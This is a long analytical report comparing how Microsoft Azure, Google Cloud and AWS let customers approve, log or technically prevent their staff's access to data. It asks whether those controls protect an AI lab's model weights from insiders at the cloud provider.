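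In 2020 the feature was a preview that worked only with keys stored outside Google. Google now also offers it with Cloud HSM, which stores keys in tamper-resistant hardware that Google runs. Cloud HSM is easier to operate, but the lab depends on Google's equipment to enforce a refusal. With an external key, a refusal still works if Google's systems fail to enforce it, because the key is stored outside Google.

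Google claimed in the 2020 whitepaper that it had no way to decrypt a customer's stored data without the customer's approval, which the customer could withhold for any reason. Google Cloud (2025) repeats that customers who use external keys can refuse for any reason. The decryption claim is plausible for stored data, but an engineer who logs in to a machine already running the model does not need the key.

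The lab also has to trust the stated reason, because Google's systems supply it and the lab usually cannot tell whether a request marked as routine really is. The policy works well when an engineer gives the true reason, but it works against a dishonest engineer only if Google's software assigns the reason in a way the engineer can't influence.

The feature can also cover the key that signs approvals. Google recommends this combination to customers who want its staff's requests to go ahead only with a signature from the customer's key. It is the strongest form of customer approval that Google offers, because an approval would have no valid signature if the lab's key system blocked use of the key.

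### Automatic approval

During a time-sensitive outage, Google can approve a request itself. It records the request as "auto approved", and the customer can see it in the Access Approval history and in the usual Access Transparency entries. Engineers must still be on the access list for the resource, but they don't have to wait for the customer's approval. Google also approves legal requests automatically, according to its description of the request statuses.

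These cases used to bypass Access Approval without creating a request. The new status gives the customer no say, but it provides a record, which Lockbox for Azure does not. A lab could set an alarm for each automatic approval and immediately ask Google what happened.

At launch, and again in the 2020 whitepaper, Google also reserved the right to skip approval during a security incident. Its current descriptions of automatic approval mention outages and legal requests but not security incidents, so it is unclear whether Google now waits for approval before investigating a suspected theft or a hacked machine. Google may treat some incidents as outages, and it still lists security reviews among its reasons for access. A lab should ask Google about this, since a suspected theft of its weights would lead to such a review.

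Google used to exempt some European customers from automatic approval. In September 2025 it said that it disabled automatic approval for workloads under two sets of "sovereign" controls, which are meant to keep data under European control. In July 2026 Google Cloud still promised this for two packages, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. By 27 August Google had removed the promise from Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, and it had not restored it by 2 September. The release notes in Google Cloud's *Access Approval*, which run to 7 September, do not mention the change.

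Google may have ended the exemption or only deleted the sentence about it. The contract terms do little to settle which. An archived version of Google Cloud's *Scope of Data Boundary by Partners Solutions*, which uses the partner package's newer name, lists the included Google controls as Access Transparency, external key management and Key Access Justifications, but not Access Approval. Since Google has dropped the public promise, European customers should assume that automatic approval can apply to them unless Google confirms the exemption in writing.

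The exemption was of limited use to labs in any case. According to Google Cloud's *EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications*, the package's supported products include virtual machines and storage, but not Vertex AI or Cloud TPU. By default, the package also turns off some of Google's internal diagnostics to protect the contents of memory when the infrastructure fails. Labs would want this feature everywhere, since those contents may include weights.

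A lab outside these packages can still use its own signing key together with Key Access Justifications. Google recommends this combination immediately after describing automatic approval, which suggests the combination may also block automatic approvals. But Google does not explain what its engineers do if the customer's key system rejects a signing request during an outage. A lab that depends on this rejection should test it with Google before an outage.

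### What the log leaves out

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five kinds of access that do not create a log entry. The same exclusions apply to Access Approval, so the customer neither approves these accesses nor sees them in the log.

Google creates no entry if the law forbids it from telling the customer, for instance under a secrecy order. The lab might then find no trace of a legal request that would otherwise have appeared as automatically approved.

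There is also no entry if the customer itself gave the employee access. For example, a lab might add Google engineers to its project to help a model run faster on TPUs. The engineers then count as the lab's own users, and their actions appear in Cloud Audit Logs, the ordinary record of what a customer's users do, if the lab has enabled it. This exclusion is reasonable, but a lab that works closely with its host can easily overlook it. The lab should give such engineers access to a test model where possible, and remove their access when the work ends.

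Another exclusion covers access that does not target customer data. Google's example is an employee who queries the average size of the records in a database that holds several customers' content. The result reveals almost nothing about any one customer. The exclusion is harder to apply when an engineer examines a faulty server and happens to see what is in its memory, because it depends on what the access targets, not on what the employee sees.

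The names of resources, including projects, buckets, virtual machines and clusters, are excluded too. Google's support staff routinely see bucket names, as the 2020 whitepaper acknowledged. An insider can learn from a name where to look for the weights, though not the weights themselves, so a lab should not name a bucket after an unreleased model.

The widest exclusion covers Google's standard automated systems. These do most of the work in a cloud, such as storing and copying files, decrypting them for the customer's programs and moving virtual machines between servers. If each of these operations created an entry, the log would be too long to use, and a cloud could not run if customers had to approve each one. In 2020 Google therefore described Access Transparency as a log of "manual targeted accesses".

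Because of this exclusion, a Google engineer who changes the deployed software that reads the lab's files may trigger neither an approval request nor a log entry. The lab therefore depends on Google to control changes to that software.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google runs its services on Borg, a system that distributes programs across its machines. When somebody deploys a program, Binary Authorization for Borg checks it to ensure that it comes from code that other people have reviewed, especially if the program can read sensitive data.

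Suppose an engineer wants to add a few lines to a storage service so that it copies certain files to another account. The engineer has to submit the change to Google's code base, where more than one person, including a verified owner of that code, reviews it for security and privacy. When somebody deploys the new version, the system checks that it came from reviewed code. The running program then receives cryptographic credentials, which it uses to prove its identity to other Google services and get data from them.

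The credentials prevent the engineer from skipping the review by writing a separate program. Only the people responsible for a service, generally its site reliability engineers, can deploy or change programs that run under its identity, so the engineer's program would not have the identity needed to open the lab's files.

This check is a serious obstacle for someone who acts alone, but it is weaker against two colleagues who cooperate or a harmful change that reviewers do not recognise. A program that loads weights has a legitimate reason to read all of them, so the dangerous part of a change could be as small as a different destination for the weights. Google claims only that the check "reduces the potential" for one employee, or a thief with one employee's account, to reach user data through code.

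It is also unclear how often the check stops a deployment. Google called it an "enforcement check" in 2020, but said it alerts a service's owners when code does not meet the requirements, so that they can correct the problem. In its current description, Google again mentions an alert and does not say that the system blocks the deployment. An alert may not be enough to protect weights, because they may be copied before the owners react. The owners may also be the insider's own team.

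As a further safeguard, a central Google security group outside that team monitors the "deployment integrity logs", which record exceptions to the rules, so that unreviewed code does not run unnoticed in privileged environments. According to the 2020 whitepaper, customers cannot see these logs. A lab therefore has no direct way to find out how often Google makes exceptions, or whether any involved a program that could read its weights.

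## Amazon's approach: removing operator access instead of asking for approval

AWS does not appear to offer a general equivalent of the customer approval that Microsoft and Google provide. Its main public description of operator access mentions no step at which a customer approves or refuses a request. Instead, AWS has built several core services so that its operators have no technical means of reading customer data, so there is no such access for the customer to approve. For other services, it relies on internal controls.

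AWS calls the stricter design zero operator access and lists five services that have it: its key management service, EC2 (which rents out virtual machines), Lambda (which runs short programs), its managed Kubernetes service and the messaging app Wickr. The list, which may be incomplete, doesn't include Bedrock or Amazon S3, the storage service where customers often keep large files. A lab that rents machines from AWS therefore gets the stricter design for the machines that run its model, but not necessarily for the storage that holds its files.

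### Authorisation without a request

AWS does make some access depend on the customer's authorisation, but software checks for it. Suppose a lab stores its weights in Amazon S3, encrypted with its own key. When the lab's serving software requests the files, S3 has to use that key to decrypt them. A mechanism called Forward Access Sessions makes S3 prove that it is acting on the lab's request, and CloudTrail, the log of activity in the lab's account, records the action. AWS says that no "super-user key" lets its services open a customer's resources in another service without the customer's "implicit authorization".

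The lab gives its authorisation implicitly by using the service, so nobody there reviews approval requests. If the mechanism works as described, an operator cannot make S3 decrypt the files without a request from the lab, but it does not protect weights already in a machine's memory.

Customers have a little more control over support. AWS says its support staff have no access to customer data and work through dedicated roles with documented permissions. A customer can disable these roles and see each use of them in CloudTrail. A lab can therefore block support staff entirely, but it can't approve or reject their requests individually.

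### How AWS controls its own staff

AWS gives employees access only to the systems a task requires, and only for as long as it requires them. Operators sign in from secured workstations with hardware tokens and receive short-lived credentials. Their tools permit a limited range of operations and require more than one person to approve sensitive ones. AWS does not define "sensitive" or state how long the credentials last. AWS's *Mitigating Unauthorized Access to Data* adds that different people must handle access requests and approvals.

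On paper, the logging is thorough. AWS has no shared team accounts, so it can trace every action to one person. Software on each machine quickly sends its records to a central system run by the security team, and an alert goes off if the software stops. Operators' managers and the separate security organisation receive periodic summaries. Different teams run the systems that grant access and the systems that monitor it, so an insider who wants to leave no trace has to defeat both.

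AWS claims that its checks ensure "no security event could go undetected". No monitoring system can guarantee that, so a lab should treat the claim as a goal. The cases that matter most here are those in which staff have to enter internal systems that may hold customer data, for example to fix a fault. AWS then adds "an additional layer of control" to restrict, evaluate and monitor the access, but it does not explain what the layer consists of, whether it changes in an emergency or how often staff need such access.

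### The Nitro System

On many servers, an administrator of the hypervisor (the virtualisation layer) can read the memory of every virtual machine. AWS designed the Nitro System to remove that power. It launched Nitro in 2017, and all modern EC2 machines now run on it. Nitro moves storage and networking tasks onto separate cards designed by AWS and runs only a small hypervisor on the main processor. A security chip blocks unauthorised changes to the server's firmware.

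An operator who maintains a Nitro server cannot open a command line on it. Anthony Liguori, an AWS vice president and engineer, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that operators can only send commands from a restricted set, none of which can reach customer data. He adds that the system has no equivalent of "root", the account that can do anything on an ordinary server. If the crashing server from the earlier example were an EC2 machine, an AWS operator could presumably restart it or replace the hardware, but the lab's own engineers would have to examine the software running on it.

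Those engineers are an obvious remaining route to the weights. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how a customer with very sensitive data can shut them out too, by building a machine image that provides an isolated environment and lets the customer verify what software it started with.

AWS also makes the Nitro claim in its contract. Section 96 of its Service Terms, last updated in May 2026, states that AWS personnel have "no technical means or APIs" to read, copy or otherwise access a customer's content on a Nitro machine, or on an encrypted virtual disk attached to one. A lab's model weights on a rented machine are part of that content. The clause is stronger than a promise not to look, because it would be false if AWS had a tool that let staff read customers' machines, even if nobody used it.

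Section 96 does not cover unencrypted disks or files in Amazon S3. The terms also exclude resource names and tags from the customer's content, much as Google leaves resource names out of its log.

AWS makes the same case at conferences. Its slides for a 2026 summit on confidential computing call the contract terms "legally binding, not just technical documentation" (AWS, 2026). The description is fair, and because the terms are binding, their exact wording is a better guide than a speaker's summary, which has less room for qualifications.

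### What NCC Group examined

The slides also state that NCC Group, a cybersecurity firm, affirmed all of Nitro's security claims in 2023. AWS commissioned NCC's review, which affirmed the claims only for Nitro's design. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German version of NCC's report, assessed seven claims, including that AWS staff cannot log in to the server, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that servers run only tested and signed software. It found that the design fully supported all seven.

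The design would limit a dishonest operator in several ways. Operators need a token for each command that covers only specified resources and soon expires. AWS stores its permission rules as code, and colleagues review changes before they are made. Quotas limit how many servers one operator can affect.

AWS also designed Nitro without an emergency procedure for bypassing its security. It could leave one out because the wider system tolerates the loss of a server. Redford and Kuan compare the effect of a malicious operator to that of a minor hardware failure, since the operator might interrupt a customer's work but could not read it. Customers bear some of the disruption, because AWS's contract lets it terminate or replace their EC2 resources when something fails.

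The reviewers interviewed Nitro's developers, including the lead engineer, read internal documents and watched demonstrations over shared screens. They did not test the system or examine the implementation in detail, and they could not vouch that the implementation matched the design. The review also excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the software on them, and physical security.

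The hypervisor is an important omission because it manages the memory that holds a running model. The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro without a login for operators, but much weaker evidence that the software beneath a lab's machine has no flaw that would let someone read the weights.

AWS's 2026 slides describe further work on this layer. They cite a new white paper on the "Nitro Isolation Engine" and describe progress "from hardware isolation to mathematical proof of correctness". Such a proof can show that code does what its specification requires, which interviews cannot. Customers would still have to trust that the specification covers the right things and that AWS runs the verified code on its servers.

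### Bedrock's deployment accounts

Nitro protects EC2 customers from EC2's operators. With Bedrock, however, AWS runs the models in accounts that belong to its own Bedrock team. If those accounts use ordinary EC2 machines, the Bedrock team is the customer. EC2 customers can normally log in to their own virtual machines, so Nitro alone would not stop a Bedrock engineer from doing so.

AWS instead emphasises keeping each lab out of its deployment account. This protects customers' prompts but also prevents the lab from inspecting the machines that hold its weights. AWS describes no log or approval request from which the lab could learn when an operator entered the account.

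For Bedrock in general, AWS describes the minimum rights, time limits, logging and audits that it applies across the company. These controls restrict operators' access but don't eliminate it. AWS makes the stronger claim, that operators have no access, only for Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine, which loads a model and computes its answers.

### How Mantle keeps operators out

Liguori, who is also Mantle's lead engineer, explains its design in the AWS post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which the aggregator pbnews dates to 23 December 2025. Mantle applies the Nitro approach one layer higher, to the machines where the Bedrock team runs models.

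AWS's most concrete change is to install no interactive tools anywhere in Mantle. Liguori names three that are missing: Secure Shell (SSH), the standard way to open a command line on a remote machine; Session Manager, AWS's own tool for the same purpose; and a serial console, which gives text access to a machine even when its network connection has failed and is therefore well suited to break-glass access. Without these tools, an engineer who steals a colleague's password, or persuades a colleague to approve a request, still has no command line from which to copy the weights.

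An engineer might try to put a login tool back through a software update, so Mantle accepts only signed updates and verifies the signature before deployment. AWS also describes the computing environment as "immutable", meaning nobody should be able to change the software on a machine after it starts.

Attestation is meant to show that a machine started with the approved software. As the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its software, called a measurement, which changes if the software changes in any way. NitroTPM, a security component of the Nitro System, signs the measurements so that nobody can forge them. Another system can then compare them with those of the approved version.

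According to Liguori, these signed measurements back the services in Mantle that handle model weights and process prompts. His post does not explain which system checks the measurements or what happens when they are wrong. The strongest arrangement would withhold the key to the weights until the machine passed the check, so altered software could not decrypt them. If a wrong measurement only set off an alarm, the altered software might copy the weights before anyone responded.

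Liguori also does not cite an independent review of Mantle. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the managed Kubernetes service, which has a similar design. As with the Nitro review, NCC relied on design documents and statements from AWS staff, and could not attest that the implementation matched them.

### What AWS promises about weights

AWS states its central promise in terms of Bedrock customers' data. Liguori writes that no AWS operator can sign in to the underlying machines or access "any customer data, such as inference prompts or completions" (the model's answers). AWS's summary of the post uses the same term, describing a design that eliminates any technical means for operators "to access customer data". Weights appear only in the sentence about attestation.

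In practice, much of the design also protects weights. Operators cannot log in to a machine, so they cannot reach anything in its memory, whether it belongs to the lab or to a customer. Signed updates and attestation also help protect weights, and Liguori explicitly applies both to the services that handle weights.

The wording matters where AWS could treat model weights differently from customer data. Mantle's operators still run the service through automation and APIs, which AWS describes as protecting customer data. A tool that moved a model's files between regions, or exported them to test a new chip, would expose no prompts and could be consistent with every promise in the post. AWS must have some way to put weights on new machines, since it serves models in many regions.

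The post also doesn't describe where the weights are stored before Mantle loads them. AWS has to store the copy a lab delivers, control which programs can read it and hold the key that decrypts it. An insider who could read the stored copy wouldn't need access to Mantle. A lab would want AWS to state explicitly that its promise covers weights, including both the stored copy and the copy loaded in Mantle.

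### Repairs without a login

AWS does not describe what Mantle's engineers do in an emergency beyond saying that they administer the service through automation and secure APIs. If a machine serving a model keeps crashing, automated tools can probably take it out of service, start a replacement from the approved software and reload the weights. If a recent update caused the fault, engineers can probably return to the previous signed version. For most outages, these steps are probably faster than logging in to each machine.

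A fault that reappears on every new machine is harder to deal with. Engineers can study the logs and measurements that the service already produces or try to reproduce the fault on a test machine. If they need more information, they have to write new diagnostic code, get it approved and signed, and deploy it, even in an emergency when they would otherwise have logged in.

This is an improvement for the lab in one respect, because a release leaves specific code that others can examine, whereas an engineer with a command line can decide what to do as they go along. But a release can reach many machines at once, and reviewers may check it less carefully during an outage. AWS does not say whether Mantle has a faster approval route for urgent fixes. Any such route would be Mantle's nearest equivalent to break-glass access.

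Liguori also doesn't say whether Mantle saves the contents of memory when a program crashes. As on Azure, such a file could include weights.

### Exceptions

Liguori mentions no exceptions to zero operator access in Mantle. In a separate overview of privacy features, AWS says it generally bans its staff from remotely accessing customer data unless the customer requests the access, AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse, or the law requires it. This policy covers Bedrock, EC2 and well over a hundred other services. Unlike Microsoft and Google, AWS makes no exception for outages, and it says the ban applies even to access for "service maintenance".

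These exceptions set out when AWS may access data, while the claims of zero operator access for Nitro and Mantle concern whether its staff are able to, so the two do not necessarily conflict. An investigator with a valid reason under the policy would still be unable to log in to a Mantle machine.

Software could still do some of the investigator's work. AWS's Service Terms mention automated abuse detection in Bedrock, so at least some programs can examine traffic without giving an operator a command line, and AWS could presumably write others. The overview also defines customer data as personal data that customers upload to their AWS accounts. That would not normally include the weights of a model on Bedrock, so neither the ban nor its exceptions determine what staff may do with those weights.

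### Who can sign an update

Because Mantle has no login to attack, an insider's best route into it is an approved change to its software. Liguori writes that signing and verification ensure "only approved code runs on Mantle", but he does not say who approves the code, how many people must agree or who controls the signing key.

AWS is more specific about the Kubernetes service. In *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, it says that changes to the tools its staff use to manage the service always require review and approval by several people. Software reaches the machines only through a trusted pipeline, which no employee can bypass. AWS also has a general rule that the person who requests a change cannot approve it. Mantle probably follows similar rules, since it comes from the same company and AWS also claims zero operator access for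 it, but AWS has not published Mantle's rules.

Even strict signing rules have the same weakness as Google's code review, because reviewers may approve a harmful change without recognising it. AWS would then sign the update, and the machines would run it. Attestation would not detect the problem, because it checks that the software matches the approved version, which contains the harmful change.

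Attestation would protect the lab against AWS more effectively if someone outside AWS also knew what the approved measurements should be, but Liguori describes no such role for labs. A lab that rents EC2 machines can check its own software using NitroTPM attestation, which AWS has made available to EC2 customers. In Bedrock, AWS writes and signs the software and, as far as Liguori's description shows, is the only party that checks it.

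### Which models run on Mantle

AWS does not appear to publish a list of which Bedrock models run on the older engine and which on the newer one. Part of the confusion comes from the name "Mantle", which can mean the engine or the endpoint, the web address to which customers send requests. AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* separates the two. The engine runs the models, with deployment accounts and zero operator access, while "bedrock-mantle" is the endpoint.

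| Models | Evidence that they run on the new engine |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT OSS and NVIDIA's Nemotron | AWS states it directly |
| Claude | Customers can reach Claude through the bedrock-mantle endpoint |
| Qwen, Kimi and GLM | Third-party documentation lists them on Mantle |

AWS's direct statement concerns models whose weights anyone can download. Zero operator access protects the prompts that people send to GPT OSS or Nemotron, but the weights of these models are not secret.

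Claude is the more important case, and the evidence that it runs on the new engine is indirect but fairly strong. AWS says in a May notice, *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* (2026), that the bedrock-mantle endpoint supports Anthropic's Messages API, the standard format for requests to Claude. LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, documentation for a tool that calls many companies' models, lists Claude Mythos Preview as available through the endpoint. OpenClaw's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle* also lists Claude, along with Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Since AWS describes the endpoint as the way into the new engine, Claude models that customers call through it presumably run on that engine. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which Amazon has said run on Bedrock's own inference engine.

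A request to Bedrock's older endpoint may still end up on Mantle, because customers can also call GPT OSS through that endpoint even though Mantle serves the model. Anthropic also offers Claude through both routes. Its *Deploy Claude Desktop on 3P with Amazon Bedrock Mantle* distinguishes Mantle from the "standard" Bedrock connection but doesn't make clear whether the same machines answer both.

If they do not, AWS may hold copies of the same Claude model on both engines. A customer can protect its prompts by choosing the Mantle endpoint, but that choice does not protect Anthropic's weights. An insider could try to steal the copy on the older engine, where AWS restricts operator access but does not claim to have removed it.

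## Whether these procedures cover a lab's weights

Microsoft and Google ask only their customers for approval, so a lab that rents machines from them can be asked to approve access to its weights if it uses a supported service and has turned on the approval tool. The same probably applies to a lab that runs its own service on the host's machines. In a host-run service, a request would go to the business that uses the model and would concern that business's own data.

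Neither company mentions weights in its list of services that support approval. Whether the procedures cover weights has to be inferred from how each company defines customer data, which AI services it lists and what terms it applies to other companies' models.

### Weights on rented machines

A lab's files in its own account look like customer data in the ordinary sense. Google Cloud formally defines Customer Data in its main customer agreement, but a clause about resellers in its Service Specific Terms suggests what the term means. The clause concerns data that a customer provides through its account and data that the customer derives from it by using Google's services. Weights that a lab uploads fit the first description, and weights that it trains on Google's machines should fit the second, because they come from training data the lab provided.

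Google also defines a "Customer Model", which includes any model that a customer owns and uploads to Google's AI services. Google claims no ownership of such a model. It states in these terms that the answers generative models produce are Customer Data, but it does not state this about Customer Models. The omission is probably harmless, because a model file is still data that the customer provided.

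Google's terms include a more direct promise for customers who fine-tune Google's own models: neither Google nor any third party the customer hasn't authorised may access or use the fine-tuned model. The terms contain no such statement about a model the customer developed itself, so a lab has to rely on the general protection for Customer Data.

Even with that protection, Google may hold copies of the weights that the lab didn't make. When a customer chooses a region for its files, Google may replicate them in other regions of the same country, for purposes that include backup, debugging and support. An engineer would presumably need the same approval to open one of those copies. But automated systems normally make the copies, and Access Transparency does not log what those systems do.

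A smaller lab that buys Google Cloud through a reseller should also check who owns the "organizational resource" (the top-level container for a company's projects) that holds its files. If the reseller owns it, Google handles the data under its agreement with the reseller, not under its usual data processing terms with the lab.

Microsoft's Lockbox documentation uses the term "customer data" throughout but doesn't define it. Its example of a remote desktop session on a customer's virtual machine suggests that everything on the machine counts as customer data, since an engineer in that session could open any file. On AWS, the lab should rely on the Nitro contract rather than the privacy overview, because the contract's term "content" covers weights, while the overview deals only with personal data.

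Google's list of supported services covers most of the places where a lab would keep weights. Besides virtual machines, storage and TPUs, it includes Persistent Disk (virtual disks attached to machines), Managed Lustre (a file system fast enough to feed many chips at once) and the Storage Transfer Service, which moves large sets of files. Lockbox's June 2025 list omits Azure Machine Learning, so a lab using it might get requests about the underlying storage but not about the service itself. Customers can use control PA-8 in Microsoft's cloud security benchmark to check whether Lockbox applies to a particular service.

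A lab could also upload its model to Google's AI platform and serve it from there. Google Cloud's *Supported services* listed this platform as Vertex AI in May 2026 and as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform by September. A Chinese edition of the list from November, Google Cloud's *支援的服務*, shows that the parts of the platform that support approval include online and batch prediction, training, tuning and the registry where customers keep their models.

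But Google's note on the entry refers customers to the platform's limitations on Access Transparency. According to Google Cloud, the log omits staff access when a customer uses a custom container to serve a model it trained itself. A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A lab with its own serving software would almost certainly use a custom container, so the exception covers the most likely case.

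Google does not say whether it still asks for approval in that case. Because it refers to the limitation in the approval list, a lab should assume that it might not. The lab would be better protected running the model on virtual machines or TPUs that it rents directly, because their entries in the list have no such note.

### Models that the host runs

Suppose a bank uses the version of Claude that Google manages, and a machine running the model develops a fault. If the bank has turned on Access Approval, a Google engineer may have to ask the bank before reading its prompts. The request would name a resource in the bank's project. Claude's weights are almost certainly not in that project, because Google runs the model for many customers. An engineer who needs only the weights accesses none of the bank's data, so Google has no reason to ask the bank. Google does not describe sending a request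 to Anthropic either.

An insider trying to steal weights has no interest in the bank's prompts and can avoid triggering an approval request by not accessing them. Some repairs might expose both the prompts and the weights, in which case the bank's refusal would also protect the weights. But the bank would probably approve, since it wants the model working again and loses little if somebody copies Anthropic's weights. It is also unclear whom Google would ask if the faulty machine were handling prompts from hundreds of businesses.

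Google's service terms distinguish a Customer Model from a "Separate Offering", which is a model or other product that Google makes available under separate terms, such as an open-source licence or another company's conditions. Claude fits the definition of a Separate Offering, although the definition does not name it. Claude would then be a Customer Model when Anthropic deploys it in its own account on Google's AI platform, and a Separate Offering when the bank uses Google's managed version, even if the weights were identical.

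Under Google's terms, customers in the European Economic Area who leave Google can export their Customer Data, settings and applications, but not material protected by a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets, such as another company's model. Another clause forbids customers to extract components of Google's AI services or models. These clauses help protect Anthropic against the bank, but they don't restrict Google's own staff.

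Google's list doesn't make clear whether the bank could refuse access even to its prompts. The list of Agent Platform features that support approval doesn't name partner models or generative AI. It does include "online prediction", which could cover requests to Claude, since the model answers while the customer waits, but Google doesn't say so. The platform's list for Access Transparency, which still uses the platform's old name, does include "Generative AI on Vertex AI". The bank might therefore see access in its logs that it had no chance to refuse.

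Paying for reserved capacity probably makes no difference. For some partner models, Google Cloud sells "provisioned throughput", which reserves capacity for a fixed fee but presumably doesn't put a copy of the weights in the bank's own project.

OpenAI's models on Google Cloud are still in preview, and under the July 2026 service terms, Google's data processing terms do not apply to preview offerings unless Google states otherwise. A business that tries these models may therefore have less protection for its prompts than it would with a finished service.

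The evidence also suggests that Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure. MSDynamicsWorld, a trade site, reports that Microsoft hosts its OpenAI service on its own servers, with no connection to the model providers while the models run. This is more direct evidence than Microsoft's general description of its catalogue.

Microsoft's list of the data it protects in this service includes prompts, completions, training data and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), but not the model providers' weights. All the listed data comes from the business that uses the model, and Microsoft promises not to make it available to OpenAI or other model providers.

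Lockbox's list of services includes "OpenAI". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reads this entry as Azure OpenAI, the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. If so, the entry does not help OpenAI, because a business that uses Azure OpenAI has its own subscription, in which OpenAI normally has no role. OpenAI could refuse a request only if the weights were in a subscription that it controlled, which is unlikely when Microsoft runs the service.

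Lockbox's list also includes "Azure AI Services", a group of ready-made tools for tasks such as speech and translation. That name may be out of date. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert reports in its *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that Microsoft split the contract section of that name in June 2026 and moved the terms for these tools to a section called "Foundry Tools and Content Safety". A new name would not change who receives a request, because that depends on the subscription. SAMexpert also reports that Microsoft removed Customer Lockbox from a list of compliance services, but that list covers Microsoft 365, not Azure.

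A business that fine-tunes a model can have a claim to some of the weights. An adapter is typically a small set of additional weights that works only with the original model. Google calls an adapter that a customer creates with its own data a "Customer Adapter Model" and claims no ownership of it. Model tuning is among the Google services that support approval, so the business might be able to refuse access to its adapter, but not to the far more valuable original model.

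On Bedrock, AWS describes no approval step for either the lab or the businesses that use its models.

### Models that the lab runs

If Anthropic runs its own services in ordinary customer accounts on the three clouds, Microsoft and Google could send it approval requests, as they could to any lab that rents machines. On AWS, it would be covered by the Nitro contract.

The public descriptions name Anthropic as the operator but do not specify what kind of account holds the weights. Anthropic could have a special arrangement in which the host's engineers manage part of the system, and ordinary approval rules might not fit it. Either way, a business that buys the service probably would not be asked to approve access to the weights, because they would not be in its account.

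Microsoft's contract categories don't show whether these procedures cover a lab's weights. According to SAMexpert, "Foundry Models sold by Azure" come under Microsoft's own service terms, with additional terms for particular models. Other companies' models in the catalogue are "Non-Microsoft Products" and have their own licences. The category determines which terms the buyer accepts, but Lockbox finds an approver using the subscription that holds the weights, which the category doesn't identify.

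Lockbox does not cover the Claude models in Foundry that run outside Azure. If Anthropic rents machines for them from another cloud provider, that provider's procedures apply.

### Whom each host asks

The table covers cases where the customer has turned on the approval tool and none of the exceptions applies. "Documented" means the host describes the arrangement publicly, and "inferred" means the arrangement follows from other published facts.

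| Host | Arrangement | Whom the host asks | About what | Published basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rented machines | The lab | Its virtual machines and storage | Lockbox's list of services | Documented for the services; inferred for weights |
| Microsoft | Host-run | The business using the model | Its own data | "OpenAI" entry in Lockbox's list | Inferred; any right of the lab is unknown |
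| Microsoft | Lab-run on Azure | Probably the lab | The machines it uses | Anthropic's role as operator | Inferred; type of account unknown |
| Google | Rented machines | The lab | Its virtual machines, TPUs and storage | Access Approval's list of services | Documented for the services; inferred for weights |
| Google | Host-run | Possibly the business using the model | Its own data | Agent Platform entry in the same list | Unknown for partner models; any right of the lab is unknown |
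| Google | Lab-run on Google Cloud | Probably the lab | The machines it uses | Anthropic's role as operator | Inferred; type of account unknown |
| Amazon | Rented machines | Nobody | No request | AWS's account of operator access; Nitro contract | Lack of access documented for Nitro; lack of requests inferred |
| Amazon | Host-run | Nobody | No request | AWS's description of Bedrock | Inferred; any right of the lab is unknown |
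| Amazon | Lab-run on AWS | Nobody | No request | Same as for rented machines | Inferred; type of account unknown |

### Rights in private contracts

The sources for the three host-run rows do not describe a right for the lab to approve access to its weights, but some labs may have one. Google's service terms and Microsoft's Lockbox documentation are for businesses that buy cloud services, while a lab supplies its model under a separate agreement. An approval right would most naturally appear in that agreement, which the companies negotiate individually and usually keep confidential.

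Even long public terms about a model can leave open whether these procedures cover its weights. In January 2026, Microsoft added terms for models from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs to its public Product Terms. SAMexpert reports that the terms for each provider ran to several thousand words, on subjects such as intellectual property, export controls and content filtering. By June, Microsoft had replaced them with a reference to a documentation page, which it can change without an entry in the monthly change log. These terms set conditions for a model's buyer, so they are the wrong place to look for limits on Microsoft's engineers.

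Some labs may well have negotiated a right of this kind. A leading lab has bargaining power because its models attract business to the cloud, and a theft would probably hurt the lab more than the host. Hosts could seek the lab's approval and still keep their promises to withhold customers' prompts from it, because a request could include the machine, the reason and the length of access without revealing anything a customer had typed.

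The host has reasons to refuse, though. Agreeing would let a supplier delay repairs to a service that the host sells under its own name, in many regions and at any hour. Google also develops models that compete with Claude and GPT, and it may not want a competitor involved in its repairs. A host would probably find it easier to notify the lab after each access than to wait for its consent.

Securities filings could provide better evidence, because listed companies sometimes have to publish important contracts, although they can often redact sensitive passages. Another possible source is the safety frameworks in which Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI describe how they manage the risks of their most capable models. To settle the question, either kind of document would have to give the lab a right to refuse access by the host's staff, or at least a right to be told about it. A general commitment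 to protect weights would not be enough.

### Oracle and specialist AI clouds

The same questions apply when a lab rents machines from Oracle or from a specialist AI cloud such as CoreWeave. A lab would need to check whether Oracle's Operator Access Control product covers the GPU servers that run the model, because controlling access to a database server would not protect weights held elsewhere.

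When a specialist cloud only rents out machines, the lab is its customer and can ask for approval rights in the contract, but being a customer doesn't automatically give it those rights. If the cloud rents out whole physical servers, the lab should also ask who can use each server's management controller, a separate computer that lets staff operate the server remotely even when its main software isn't running. Requiring approval for ordinary logins would be of limited use if staff could use the controller to restart the server with different software.

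## Insiders at the cloud provider

Approval procedures work best with honest engineers, who sometimes make mistakes or request more access than a repair needs. How well the procedures stop a dishonest insider depends on who else is involved. An engineer acting alone has to deceive their colleagues, but colluding staff can approve one another's requests. If the host's executives order the theft, the staff who would normally prevent it are told to help.

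### One engineer acting alone

An engineer at the cloud provider who wants to steal a lab's model weights needs a reason to access the machine that holds them and, at a careful provider, a second person's approval. The reason is easier to get, because the engineer can wait for a real fault on that machine. The approver then has no grounds to refuse access but can still limit it. If the repair needs only a restart, the approver can grant permission to restart the machine but not to read its files.

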